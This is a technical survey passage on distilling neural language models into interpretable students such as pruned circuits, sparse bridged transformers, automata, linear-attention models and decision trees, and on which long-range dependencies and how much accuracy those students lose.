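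Another test used prompts like "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged", where the next word should be "her". The two names in the prompts used for pruning always had opposite genders, so a circuit could find the right pronoun from the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. On new prompts in which both names had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time. Drori ran the pruning 100 times and kept the 77 circuits that did well on the original prompts. On the new prompts, many of these circuits gave the right answer a probability near zero, so they had learned to choose the opposite of the second name's gender, a shortcut that the full model does not rely on.

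Drori set deleted parts to zero instead of to their average, which gives smaller circuits but may make them less faithful. Gao and colleagues also checked that deleting only the circuit ruins the full model's performance on the task. This shows that the model needs those nodes, but not that they play the same role in the pruned circuit, and some nodes in Drori's circuits represented different things before and after pruning. Predictions about the full model, like the one about long lists, are better evidence. Pruning in the RASP method could cause the same problem, although there the program has to match the transformer on its whole task, so fewer shortcuts would work.

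### Bridges between a sparse student and a dense teacher

A sparse transformer trained from scratch is not a student of anything. Its circuits may resemble those of dense models, but it was never fitted to one. To turn it into a student, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI train it alongside an existing dense transformer and connect the two with bridges, one before every attention and fully connected layer. Each bridge has a map $f_i$ that converts the teacher's hidden state into the student's format and a linear map $g_i$ that converts it back. ($f_i$ is linear too, except that it then sets all but the largest entries to zero.)

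With bridges, the computation can begin in one network and finish in the other. Write $h^T_i$ and $h^S_i$ for the hidden states of teacher and student just before layer $i$, and $T_{\ge i}$ and $S_{\ge i}$ for the rest of each network from that layer on. If $y$ is the teacher's normal output, training minimizes

$$\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(y \,\|\, S_{\ge i}(f_i(h^T_i))\big) + \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(y \,\|\, T_{\ge i}(g_i(h^S_i))\big)$$

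together with the ordinary next-word loss and a term that makes the converted hidden states match the real ones. In the first sum the teacher starts and the student finishes, and in the second it is the other way round. A student that reached the right answer by an unrelated route would do badly here, because its halfway results would be of no use to the teacher.

Gao and colleagues write that mixtures of the two networks still predict code well, but they give no figure for the loss. They train only with mixtures that switch networks once, although in principle each layer could come from either network. They also don't report top-1 agreement between the complete student and its teacher, so it is hard to compare this student's fidelity with other students'.

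The researchers report two experiments in which they changed a single value in the student and carried the change over to the four-layer teacher. In the first, the input contained a string opened with a double quotation mark. They set the student's "type of quotation mark" channel to the value for a single mark and sent the difference through the bridge, and the teacher's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. In the second, they changed a channel that is active on lines that begin with words like "while" or "if" and end in a colon. The teacher became more likely to output a colon after "return True", though the effect was weaker. Both results suggest that the student's channel corresponds to something the teacher uses, but they cover only two simple tasks, and the researchers chose the channels by hand.

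Bridges, or something like them, seem necessary because making a dense network sparse can change how it works. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a method that makes a trained dense model's attention sparse through further training. For GPT-2, the circuits before and after this training overlapped by only about 40% to 50%. The paper presents this change as intended, since the aim was a simpler model, but it makes the sparse version a poor guide to how the original worked.

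### Explaining one weight at a time

Circuits explain chosen tasks and leave most of the network unexamined. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked how many of the remaining weights a person could understand without choosing a task first. They set each weight in a sample to zero in turn and recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed most. From these passages, a language model generated up to 100 short conditions for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*".

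To test a condition, they kept the weight only where the condition held, and then only where it did not. Suppose that removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010. If keeping it only where the condition holds reduces that increase to 0.0001, the condition recovers 90% of the weight's effect. Suppose also that keeping it only in the other places recovers 10%. The score is the smaller of the first percentage and 100 minus the second, which are both 90% here. A weight counts as explained if its best condition scores at least 75% and holds at no more than half of all positions. The second requirement rules out conditions like "always".

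The strictest version of the test required a condition to hold up reliably on ten new samples of text. The shares of nonzero weights explained were, in per cent:

| Model | Text used to write the condition | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python (from the OpenAI team) | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, stories (from Drori) | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, stories (from Drori) | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
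| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The two story models are the best comparison because they have the same architecture and training data. In these models, sparsity raises the share from 1.5% to 9.6%. Among the sparse models' most influential weights, the share is about a quarter. At least 85% of the nonzero weights in every model remain unexplained. The paper's abstract gives a range of 12% to 31% for sparse models, which does not match these figures. The shares vary by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model writes the conditions, but the order of the four models stays the same.

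Most conditions depend on a single token, and few involve tokens more than two or three positions away. None tracks a state such as "inside an open string", although the circuit for quotation marks does. One reason is that the conditions are short Python snippets that cannot easily express such states, so the test may miss weights with a clear role over longer distances. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also point out that knowing when a weight matters is not the same as knowing what it computes.

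### What sparsity costs

Making a model sparser without changing its size gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights gives smaller circuits and better predictions. But Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability, because graphics chips get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks.

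Barez and colleagues report in their late-2026 survey that it is still difficult to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues don't think their method could fully explain the most capable models. They suggest training a sparse, bridged student on one narrow kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusing requests. Such a student would have to imitate much less, but someone would have to decide in advance what to look for.

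*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) keeps all the weights and limits how many neurons can be active at once. Its five-layer model of children's stories has 8,192 neurons in each fully connected layer, of which only eight are active at any position. Given a description of a neuron, a language model correctly predicted whether the neuron was active 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. For 14 of 15 prompts, 50 or fewer neurons reproduced at least 95% of the model's probability for the next word. At least in models this small, reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to eight while keeping the same loss requires a layer only about 2.3 times as wide.

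They also distilled one of these sparse layers into an ordinary dense one, the reverse of making a readable student. Each neuron in the dense copy was a mixture of about 150 of the original neurons. A sparse student of a dense teacher has to undo this kind of mixing, and nobody knows what the original parts were for an existing language model.

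## Which dependencies students lose

A finite automaton retains only its current state, so with $k$ states it can store at most $\log_2 k$ bits about what it has read. The automaton for strings without "000" needs only four states, or 2 bits. Repeating text requires far more, because each token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes up to $\log_2 50{,}000 \approx 15.6$ bits. Repeating ten arbitrary tokens therefore takes about 156 bits, or some $10^{47}$ states. Some of the automata that Weiss and colleagues extracted have 30,000 states, which is too few to reliably repeat even one token from that vocabulary.

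Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, prove this limit for every model with a fixed memory. Once such a model has finished reading, its state determines everything it goes on to write, so each state can lead to only one copy. There are $D^L$ strings of $L$ tokens from a vocabulary of $D$, and a model with $N$ states can copy at most $N$ of them. If all strings are equally likely, its error rate is at least

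$$1 - \frac{N}{D^L}$$

A model whose memory is more than one bit short of $L \log_2 D$ therefore fails on more than half of the strings. The bound also applies to recurrent networks, because a computer stores each number in the hidden state with a fixed number of bits. But their memory is much larger. A hidden state of 1,000 32-bit numbers can hold at least 2,000 tokens.

A weighted automaton student can store more than $\log_2 k$ bits because it spreads its weight over the states, but in Wei and colleagues' version the direct influence of earlier words fades within a few steps. An n-gram student keeps the last $n-1$ words exactly and nothing before them. In Nguyen's results, agreement was still rising when the context reached seven tokens.

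### Details that matter only later

The bound applies to arbitrary text, but many dependencies need much less memory. One bit, recording whether the subject is singular or plural, is enough to predict "were" in Jurafsky and Martin's sentence about the flights. Names, numbers and quotations are harder because nothing marks which of them the text will use later.

Jelassi and colleagues gave models a string of random tokens and a short sequence from it, and trained them to output whatever followed that sequence. Training strings had up to 30 tokens. When the sequence came after the string, an LSTM and Mamba, a newer recurrent design, did poorly on strings longer than those in training, while transformers lost little accuracy up to 100 tokens. When the sequence came first, the recurrent models were perfect on long strings too, because they could ignore everything that didn't match. A fixed-memory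 student is therefore most likely to lose a detail that appears in passing and matters only much later.

A transformer keeps vectors for every earlier token and can search them later, so it doesn't have to select in advance which information to keep. Jelassi and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can copy a string by matching the last $n$ tokens against the earlier text and outputting the token that came next. This can fail only if the same $n$ tokens occur twice. In 300 random letters, the chance that any five-letter sequence repeats is below $300^2/26^5$, or about 0.8%. Trained transformers seem to use much the same method. When the researchers planted duplicate sequences in the strings, accuracy began to fall only once the duplicates were five tokens long.

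The transformers learned to copy from about a hundredth as many examples as the best recurrent model needed. After training on strings of up to 50 tokens, the LSTM and Mamba dropped to zero accuracy almost as soon as the strings got longer, while a transformer with a suitable positional encoding was nearly perfect at 1,000 tokens.

The difference also appears in models trained on ordinary text. A transformer with 410 million parameters did better than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion at finding one number in a phone book of 70 or more entries. Yet the Mamba models had slightly lower perplexity than transformers of the same size. The Mamba models could copy some ordinary prose, which is compressible, but when the researchers shuffled the words, even the largest Mamba model copied no 300-token string correctly.

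### Transformers distilled into recurrent networks

Many researchers have distilled transformers into recurrent students so that they take less compute to run. These students have billions of parameters and aren't interpretable, but they show what a fixed-size memory loses even when the student is otherwise as capable as its teacher.

Most of them use linear attention, which drops the softmax from the attention formula. The sum over earlier positions then collapses into a single matrix:

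$$\text{output}_t = \sum_{s \le t} (q_t \cdot k_s)\, v_s = M_t\, q_t, \qquad M_t = M_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$$

$M_t$ stays the same size however long the text gets. Suppose it contains two values, $v_1$ and $v_2$, stored under keys of length 1. Looking up the first with $q = k_1$ returns $v_1 + (k_1 \cdot k_2)\,v_2$. If the keys are at right angles, the second term is zero and the lookup is exact. But at most $d$ keys can all be at right angles to one another in $d$ dimensions, so with more keys than that, the stored values start to mix. Newer variants reduce this mixing by fading old entries or, in DeltaNet, by checking what is already stored under a key and writing only the correction.

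In *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a student whose attention layers each covered only the last 16 tokens answered commonsense questions nearly as well as students with larger windows. On RULER, a set of tests that require finding things in long texts, scores depended heavily on window size. A 16-token window is a looser limit than an n-gram model's cutoff, because information can travel further than 16 tokens by passing through several layers.

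Li and colleagues then built hybrid students, which keep full attention in some layers and use linear attention in the rest. One full-attention layer was enough for a student to nearly match its teacher on commonsense questions. The RULER score of a student of Qwen2.5-3B rose from 0.66 with full attention in an eighth of its layers to 0.86 with a quarter and 0.91 with half. The choice of layers also mattered. The researchers restored full attention in one layer at a time in an all-linear student and kept the layers that brought its predictions closest to the teacher's. A student of Llama-3.2-3B with full attention in a quarter of its layers scored 0.75 when the layers were chosen this way and 0.46 when they were evenly spaced.

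Raje, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Attention Linearization*, tested published students on finding "needles", short facts hidden in 4,000 to 32,000 tokens of other text. The table gives each student's average score as a percentage of its own teacher's:

| Student | Full attention | Finding needles | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRWKV6-7B | none | 0.1 | 21.6 |
| Llamba-1B | none | 0.0 | 51.0 |
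| Llamba-3B | none | 0.8 | 47.0 |
| HypeNet-5B | some layers | 58.0 | 10.9 |
| Zebra-Llama-8B | some layers | 68.0 | 59.9 |
| Raje and colleagues' student of Qwen3-4B | a quarter of layers | 100.0 | 83.4 |
| Raje and colleagues' student of MiMo-7B | a quarter of layers | 100.7 | 93.4 |

The two Llamba students keep about half of their teachers' mathematical ability but almost none of their ability to find a number hidden in a text. Limited memory can't be the only cause, since storing one number takes only a few dozen bits.

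These ratios compare the accuracy of student and teacher, not how often they gave the same answer. On the longest texts with several questions, the MiMo teacher scored 76.2% and its student 100%, so they could have agreed on at most about 76% of the answers.

### Keeping a few attention heads

Bick, Xing and Gu (2026), in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, asked how little attention a student can get by with. They worked with single heads instead of whole layers:

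1. Give the teacher a synthetic lookup task, in which the text lists pairs such as "scallops: 50" and then asks for the value that goes with one of the keys.
2. Switch off each attention head in turn and record how far accuracy falls.
3. Keep the heads whose removal does the most damage, and replace all the others with recurrent ones.
4. Train the student to match the teacher, first layer by layer and then on its final outputs.

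Earlier work by the same group found that such lookups involve two kinds of head. One kind collects a key and its value into a single position, such as the line break after "scallops: 50". The other searches those positions for the right key and fetches its value.

The table below shows the results for a student of Llama-3.2-1B, which has 512 heads. The first two score columns are percentages of the teacher's average, and the last two are accuracy in per cent.

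| Heads kept | Knowledge questions | Lookup-heavy tasks | Extracting facts from documents | Synthetic lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101.4 | 49.2 | 27.7 | 13.2 |
| 5 | 100.1 | 88.3 | 66.0 | 90.0 |
| 10 | 101.3 | 95.0 | 71.1 | 99.0 |
| 20 | 101.9 | 95.8 | 72.5 | 99.3 |
| 512 | 103.0 | 98.2 | 75.3 | 99.4 |
| Teacher | 100.0 | 100.0 | 78.6 | 99.3 |

Ten heads, 2% of the total, recover most of what the fully recurrent student loses. The student shows no loss on the knowledge questions at any point, so a test limited to them would have missed the problem. The researchers used the synthetic task to choose the heads, so success on it is unsurprising. Document extraction is a fairer test, and there the ten heads close about 85% of the gap to the teacher. A student of Qwen2.5-1.5B followed the same pattern, rising from 52.1% to 96.4% on the lookup-heavy tasks with ten heads.

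A student that keeps some attention heads can use a much smaller recurrent state. Bick and colleagues kept 20 attention heads and cut the size of the recurrent state from 64 to 8, and the student scored 90.0% of the teacher's average on the lookup-heavy tasks. At a size of 4 it scored 81.0%, so the recurrent heads evidently still did some of the lookup.

The accuracies constrain fidelity more tightly on some of these tasks than on others. With ten heads, the inequality for accuracy and agreement implies that teacher and student agree on at least 98.3% of the synthetic lookups, but on document extraction their agreement could be anywhere from 49.7% to 92.5%. Bick and colleagues caution that they tested no model above 3 billion parameters, and that lookups with several steps may rely on heads that their synthetic task does not identify.

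The result suggests building readable students by adding an explicit search to a simple model instead of enlarging its memory. N-gram models that search the current text already do this, and RASP programs do it with their `select` lines. But the ten heads are part of a trained transformer, and keeping them doesn't explain how they work.

### Too little memory or too little training

A student may lose a distant word because it lacks the capacity to store it, or because it never learned to use the capacity it has. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) separate these two causes in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*. Their models use the same kinds of linear attention as students distilled from a transformer, but are not themselves distilled from one.

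To measure capacity, the researchers trained small models directly on a lookup task with random pairs of keys and values. The number of pairs a model could recall grew in proportion to the size of its recurrent state, at about one pair for every 32 numbers. Adding parameters without enlarging the state made little difference. Accuracy fell gradually as they added pairs, which is consistent with stored values mixing with one another. They adjusted the relationship between state size and recall for a larger vocabulary, and predicted that one layer of a language model could recall about 3,600 pairs. They then trained two kinds of layer on texts with 4,096 pairs, and these recalled 3,442 and 3,018.

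*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) derives a similar relationship from theory. It predicts the largest number of facts and the largest vocabulary that a model of given dimensions can handle, and the predictions closely match experiments. But the theory covers a simplified Mamba on synthetic tasks, and it is not yet known whether the exact laws hold for ordinary language.

The measured capacity of the state is far below its size in bits. When Lindqvist and Orvieto's models copied random tokens from a vocabulary of 4,096, they got about one token right for every 30 numbers in the state. Each token contains 12 bits, so each number stored about 0.4 bits, while a 32-bit number could hold 80 times as much. The memory bound can show that a student is too small for a task, but a student that meets the bound may still fail.

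To measure the effect of training, the researchers tested how well a DeltaNet language model and a comparable transformer, both trained on ordinary web text, could copy passages. Both models were given the correct preceding tokens at every step. With passages of 2,048 tokens, the transformer predicted 95.4% of the tokens correctly and DeltaNet 56%. At 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet did little better than the roughly 50% it scored without seeing the passage. After further training on copying, it got 99.8% right. Its state was no larger than before, so it already had enough memory before the extra training.

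However, accuracy on unseen ordinary text fell from 49.4% to 22.4%. Lindqvist and Orvieto therefore tried a milder change in the last fifth of ordinary training. They repeated some sentences later in the same text and gave more weight to predictions that benefit from distant context. Accuracy at extracting facts from documents rose by 18.5 percentage points, averaged over four kinds of linear attention, but perplexity on two standard tests worsened by 2.0.

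Ordinary text may contain too few examples of lookup for models to learn it. In the web text that Lindqvist and Orvieto used, only 1.7% of tokens complete a rare pair of tokens that has already appeared. A student fitted to a teacher's outputs on such text gets equally few examples.

The kind of text used in distillation may matter as well. A student normally learns from text that somebody else wrote, but when it runs alone it continues its own text, and one mistake changes the recurrent state behind every later prediction. Raje and colleagues had the student write continuations and trained it to match the teacher's probabilities at every token. After 400 million tokens, their student of Qwen3-4B scored 33.3% on a hard mathematics competition. Students trained for equally long scored 17.1% with existing text and 17.5% with the teacher's text. Raje and colleagues didn't report the same comparison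 for finding needles, and their training prompts included synthetic lookup tasks, so the perfect needle scores may come as much from practice as from the student's use of its own text.

This training would not help an interpretable student that is too small. For example, an automaton with 40 states can't learn to repeat a name from an open-ended list, whatever text it is trained on.

### A student that matches only on familiar inputs

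A student that has access to the whole text and reproduces the teacher almost perfectly in testing can still lose a dependency when the input changes. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* by simplifying one part of a transformer and leaving the rest unchanged.

The researchers' first teacher was a two-layer transformer that predicts brackets. Its training strings had 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep, and they scored its predictions of closing brackets at least 10 positions from the matching opening brackets. As far as they could tell, the first layer computes how deeply each position is nested, and the second finds the most recent unmatched opening bracket by comparing queries and keys that represent depth.

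They simplified this second layer in three ways:

- Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The researchers applied it to keys and queries from 1,000 training strings, kept the first few directions, and dropped the rest.
- Clustering sorts the keys and queries into groups, and the centre of each group replaces its members. Wang and colleagues did much the same to hidden states when they extracted automata.
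- One-hot attention gives all the weight to the highest-scoring position. Unlike the other two, it doesn't depend on any sample of data.

They then compared predictions on familiar and unfamiliar strings. Familiar strings had the same pattern of opening and closing brackets as a training string but used different bracket types. For example, "[]()" is familiar if "(){}" was in the training data. Unfamiliar strings had either new patterns or deeper nesting.

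On familiar patterns, the teacher and a version reduced from 32 dimensions to four made the same prediction nearly 100% of the time. On new patterns, the teacher was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often predicted something else. The familiar strings were also shorter, which could have made them easier, but there was also a gap in a separate test on short strings with new patterns. On deeper strings, the teacher was right about 75% of the time. A version with eight dimensions made many of the same mistakes at moderate depths but failed at depths 11 and 12, where the teacher often succeeded. Clustering produced similar gaps.

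The simplified versions seem to lose information about exact depth. They preserve whether the depth is odd or even, which is one of the strongest signals in the keys and queries, but finer differences in depth are weaker signals. The simplified versions therefore tended to attend to a bracket at the wrong depth, but an even number of positions away from the right one. Short, familiar strings may contain few brackets for them to confuse.

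One-hot attention matched the teacher on every test except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. At great depths, the teacher sometimes gives the right bracket the most attention but spreads too much over the others, and one-hot attention removes this fault. Predictions of the teacher's accuracy on deep nesting would therefore be too high if based on one-hot attention, and too low if based on SVD or clustering.

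### Repeated words in code

Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment with four-layer transformers that predict the next character of code. They trained the models on Java functions and tested them on new Java functions and on JavaScript, PHP and Go. This time they simplified one head at a time and, among the characters that the teacher predicted correctly, counted how often the prediction stayed the same.

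Agreement was consistently lower in the unfamiliar languages, but the size of the gap depended on what came next. It was small for spaces and for reserved words such as "return", which are easy to predict from nearby text, and larger for closing brackets and for names that had already appeared in the function. Reducing one head, which behaves like an induction head, from 64 dimensions to 16 cut agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in the other languages. The damage looks much smaller when averaged over all heads and characters.

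Simplification did little or no extra harm on some unfamiliar inputs. Students agreed with the original models on more deeply nested Java functions at least as often as on ordinary ones, perhaps because the surroundings of a bracket in real code often make its type clear. In an artificial task of translating instructions into commands, simplification did no extra harm when a familiar verb appeared in new combinations, and only a little when the commands were longer than in training.

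### Would wider data close the gap?

One explanation is that the researchers chose the directions and clusters using only training strings. A direction that separates depth 12 from depth 14 varies little in strings no deeper than 10, so SVD discards it. Friedman and colleagues accept that fitting the simplification on a wider range of data might narrow the gap in some cases. For example, they expect clustering to be more faithful if the sample includes deeper strings.

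But they doubt that wider data would always be enough. SVD keeps whatever varies most, though an essential feature can vary little, especially if it is rare or difficult to compute. In practice, nobody can sample every kind of input a teacher might receive. The one-hot result is a further reason for doubt, because that simplification departed from the teacher even though it uses no data.

The researchers tested only small models and simplified only one layer or head at a time. Simplifying a whole circuit at once, as most readable students do in effect, could widen the gaps.

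*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports a more encouraging result for 270 models trained to classify strings of brackets. On unfamiliar strings, each model followed one of a few rules. Features of the models' internal representations of familiar strings predicted which rule each would follow, even when the rule did not depend on those features. The two findings are compatible because picking the right rule from a short list is easier than reproducing a teacher's prediction on every string, and a feature can help predict a model's behavior without being part of the mechanism that produces it.

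### Testing for lost context

Truncating the input shows where the teacher depends on distant words. Run the teacher on the full text and again on only the last few words, and compare the probabilities of the actual next word $y$:

$$\Delta = \log p(y \mid \text{full text}) - \log p(y \mid \text{last few words})$$

Lindqvist and Orvieto used this quantity, with windows of up to 512 tokens, to decide which predictions to emphasize in training, but it can also be used to choose test positions. If a teacher assigns "Brindlewick" a probability of 0.8 given the whole story and 0.01 given only the last ten words, $\Delta$ is $\ln 80 \approx 4.4$. Agreement at positions like this one is a much better test for lost context than agreement over the whole text. A negative $\Delta$ can also reflect distant context, when an earlier passage misled the teacher, so a test of fidelity should include both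 large positive and large negative values.

A second test keeps the wording fixed and moves the cue further back. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) stated a person's year of birth, added unrelated text, and then asked for the year. The models had 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and were trained from scratch, not distilled. With no text in between, nearly all the answers were right. With 500 tokens in between, accuracy fell to between 72% and 98% for models with linear attention but stayed at 99.5% or above for transformers. With 2,000 tokens, no linear-attention model exceeded 73%. Yet many of the linear-attention models matched or beat the transformers on an average of 13 standard benchmarks.

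Such a test is worth running on the teacher first. Allen-Zhu also tried two-step questions, in which the text gives one person's year of birth and then mentions that somebody else was born in the same year. No model, transformer or linear, reliably beat random guessing. If a student distilled from one of these models also fails, it hasn't lost a dependency that its teacher captured, and if it succeeds, it isn't copying the teacher faithfully.

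Repeated words and closing brackets need scores of their own, because they are a small part of most texts. Lindqvist and Orvieto's comparison of four linear models with a transformer shows how much an average can hide. The numbers are differences in log-loss (natural logarithms), and higher means that the linear models predicted worse:

| Tokens | Linear models compared with the transformer |
|---|---|
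| All except repeated rare pairs | −0.02 to +0.04 |
| Repeated rare pairs | +0.12 to +0.22 |
| Rare token, first seen 512 or more tokens back, after a different token this time | +0.02 to +0.20 |
| Rare token, first seen 512 or more tokens back, after the same token as before | +0.52 to +0.85 |

In the last row, the transformer gave the right token roughly 1.7 to 2.3 times the probability that the linear models did. Over the whole text, however, the best linear model had a slightly lower average loss than the transformer.

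The last two rows also show that the form of the cue matters. The transformer's advantage is largest when the cue repeats the exact word that came before, which gives attention something to match. The same happened with questions about a document in which the researchers had replaced the answer with a different one, so that a model that only knew the original fact would answer wrongly. Asked the question directly, the transformer gave the new answer 16.4% of the time and the best linear model 14.4%. When the prompt instead ended with the four words that preceded the answer in the document, the rates rose to 73.8% and 60.3%.

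Most measures of fidelity give the student the correct earlier words at every position, which can hide a failure. On needle tests, the best linear model predicted 91.9% of answer tokens correctly when given the correct preceding tokens. When it had to write the answers itself, on a slightly wider set of tests, only 45.9% of its answers were completely right. If a student is meant to run on its own, it should therefore also be tested on writing whole answers, so that researchers can compare them with the teacher's.

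Finally, the test inputs should distinguish students that learned the dependency from those that use a substitute. *Position* (2026), a paper on how models change during training, recommends inputs on which the supposed mechanism still applies but competing shortcuts fail. Drori's sentences with two names of the same gender are one example. For closing brackets, an equivalent test changes the type of an opening bracket far back in the text and leaves the nearby text unchanged. If the teacher's prediction changes and the student's doesn't, the student was relying on the nearby text.

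## What a readable student costs in accuracy

Losing a dependency lowers a readable student's accuracy only when the right answer depends on it, so the drop in accuracy varies from task to task. Murdoch and Szlam's phrase lists were 6 to 11 percentage points less accurate than their LSTMs, and J-Miner's scorecards were about 6 points less accurate than their transformers.

The accuracy gap between teacher and student alone doesn't show whether distillation was worthwhile, because a tree with 15 tests will usually be less accurate than a large network, however it is fitted. The student also needs to be compared with a tree of the same size fitted directly to the true labels. If that tree is as accurate, the teacher has added nothing to the student's accuracy, and distillation is useful only for explaining the teacher.

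### Distilled trees and trees trained on the labels

Frosst and Hinton made both comparisons for their soft decision trees in 2017. Besides handwritten digits, they used board positions from the game Connect 4, where the task is to predict who wins, and capital letters described by simple numerical measurements. Test accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Data | Neural teacher | Tree trained on the labels | Distilled tree |
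|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.21 | 94.45 | 96.76 |
| Capital letters | 95.9 | 78.0 | 81.0 |
| Connect 4 | not given | 78.63 | 80.60 |

Distillation raised accuracy by two to three points each time. This closed about half of the gap to the teacher on the digits and about a sixth on the letters. Even on the digits, the distilled tree made four times as many errors as the teacher.

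Soft targets help most at the lower nodes, which have few examples to learn from. Frosst and Hinton gave up a little accuracy to keep the predictions traceable. Their tree follows only the most likely path, so a prediction from a tree eight levels deep uses eight filters. Averaging over all the paths was marginally more accurate, but it would have used all 255 filters for every prediction.

Suresh and colleagues' n-gram models of English news text gained very little from distillation. This fits the idea that distillation mainly makes up for a shortage of data, because those models had plenty of text to count and were limited mostly by their short context.

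### When a network contains a small tree

If a student matches its teacher almost everywhere, the cost in accuracy nearly disappears. Boix-Adserà's theory describes one situation in which this is possible. It measures a student $g$ by how often it disagrees with the teacher $f$ on inputs $x$ from some distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and requires

$$P_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\,[\,g(x) \ne f(x)\,] \le \epsilon$$

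with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the sample of inputs. The quantity on the left is one minus the top-1 agreement, so the student's accuracy can differ from the teacher's by at most $\epsilon$.

As before, the network must already compute a small decision tree and represent every partial path through it in its activations. Let $\varphi(x)$ be the list of those activations, and let $\mathrm{AND}_S(x)$ be 1 if $x$ satisfies all the conditions in a set $S$ and 0 otherwise. For every partial path $S$ there must be weights $w_S$, no longer than some bound $\tau$, such that

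$$w_S \cdot \varphi(x) = \mathrm{AND}_S(x)$$

The algorithm uses this property to find the tree:

1. Start with single conditions, such as "feature 7 is on".
2. For each one, fit a linear model to the activations and check whether it can predict the condition. Discard the conditions that fail.
3. Extend each remaining condition by one more, such as "feature 7 is on and feature 12 is off", and test again. Repeat up to the depth of the tree.
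4. Assemble the combinations that passed into the tree that agrees best with the network.

The search stays manageable because a network can't represent very many such combinations with short weight vectors, so the algorithm discards most candidates early. In an experiment with 100 features and random trees five levels deep, it tested about 540,000 of roughly 2.5 billion possible combinations and recovered trees that were right on 97% to 100% of inputs. With only about 8,000 tests, accuracy fell to between 69% and 81%.

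Even when a small tree would be accurate enough on its own, it may be easier to train a network first and then look for the tree inside it. Finding the smallest tree that fits a set of examples is NP-hard, and the fastest known method with a guarantee can return a tree far larger than necessary. Distillation can also need little data. If the student class can match every possible teacher as closely as desired, the number of inputs required is proportional to $\log(1/\delta)/\epsilon$, however large the two classes are. With both $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ at 5%, that is 60 times a constant.

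These results give little reason to expect similar success with language. The running time grows exponentially with the depth of the tree unless the inputs are drawn uniformly at random. The tests used networks that Boix-Adserà trained on data from a tree. When no student in the class matches the teacher, finding the best one can take far more data, and for some classes no finite amount is enough.

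### Making the teacher easier to imitate

Ordinary training gives a network no reason to behave like a small tree. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, therefore changed the training of the teacher, a GRU. Their method, tree regularization, penalizes the GRU according to how long a decision tree takes to imitate it:

$$\min_W \; \sum_n \sum_t \mathrm{loss}\big(y_{nt}, \hat{y}_{nt}(W)\big) + \lambda\, \Omega(W)$$

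$W$ stands for the GRU's weights, $y_{nt}$ for the true label of sequence $n$ at time step $t$, and $\hat{y}_{nt}$ for the GRU's prediction. To compute $\Omega(W)$, the researchers run the GRU on the training inputs, fit a tree to its yes-or-no predictions, prune the tree, and average the number of tests per input. If half the inputs take two tests and the other half take six, $\Omega(W)$ is 4. They chose this average path length over the number of nodes because a tree can have a few long branches for unusual cases and still be quick to trace for most inputs.

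Gradient descent cannot use $\Omega$ directly, since the tree-fitting algorithm provides no gradient. A second, much smaller network $\hat\Omega$ therefore learns to estimate the path length from the GRU's weights. Its own parameters $\xi$ minimize

$$\sum_{j=1}^{J} \big(\Omega(W_j) - \hat{\Omega}(W_j;\xi)\big)^2 + \varepsilon \lVert \xi \rVert^2$$

over about 100 sets of weights $W_j$ whose true path length is known. Some of these come from recent steps of the GRU's training, and others are random or come from separate training runs. The researchers refitted the estimator regularly as the GRU's weights moved away from the old examples. Refitting it once every 25 passes through the data added only about 4% to the training time of a small GRU.

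### How much accuracy the penalty costs

Wu and colleagues tested the method on hourly records of 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis, treatment histories of 53,236 patients with HIV, and speech recordings in which the GRU had to detect consonants that stop the flow of air, such as "b" and "g". They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

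The table shows how well a GRU with 100 hidden units predicted which sepsis patients were on mechanical ventilation. The GRU predicted five outcomes at once, with one tree for each, and the last column is the sum of the five trees' average path lengths.

| Model | AUC for ventilation | Total path length |
|---|---|---|
| GRU, no penalty | 0.878 | 94.2 |
| GRU, $\lambda = 70$ | 0.881 | 61.0 |
| GRU, $\lambda = 300$ | 0.868 | 54.2 |
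| GRU, $\lambda = 2{,}000$ | 0.834 | 48.2 |
| GRU, $\lambda = 5{,}000$ | 0.675 | 26.1 |
| GRU, $\lambda = 8{,}000$ | 0.503 | 13.4 |
| Tree trained on the labels | 0.851 | 76.2 |

A moderate penalty shortens the paths by a third without lowering AUC. Halving the paths lowers AUC by more than four points, and shortening them slightly further makes the GRU useless. The paper's claim that the method doesn't sacrifice predictive power is therefore true only for moderate penalties. When paths have to be short, the method still does better than most alternatives. At the same path length, its AUC was 0.05 to 0.1 higher than that of GRUs with ordinary penalties on large weights, on speech and on the sepsis tasks, and it usually beat trees trained on the labels.

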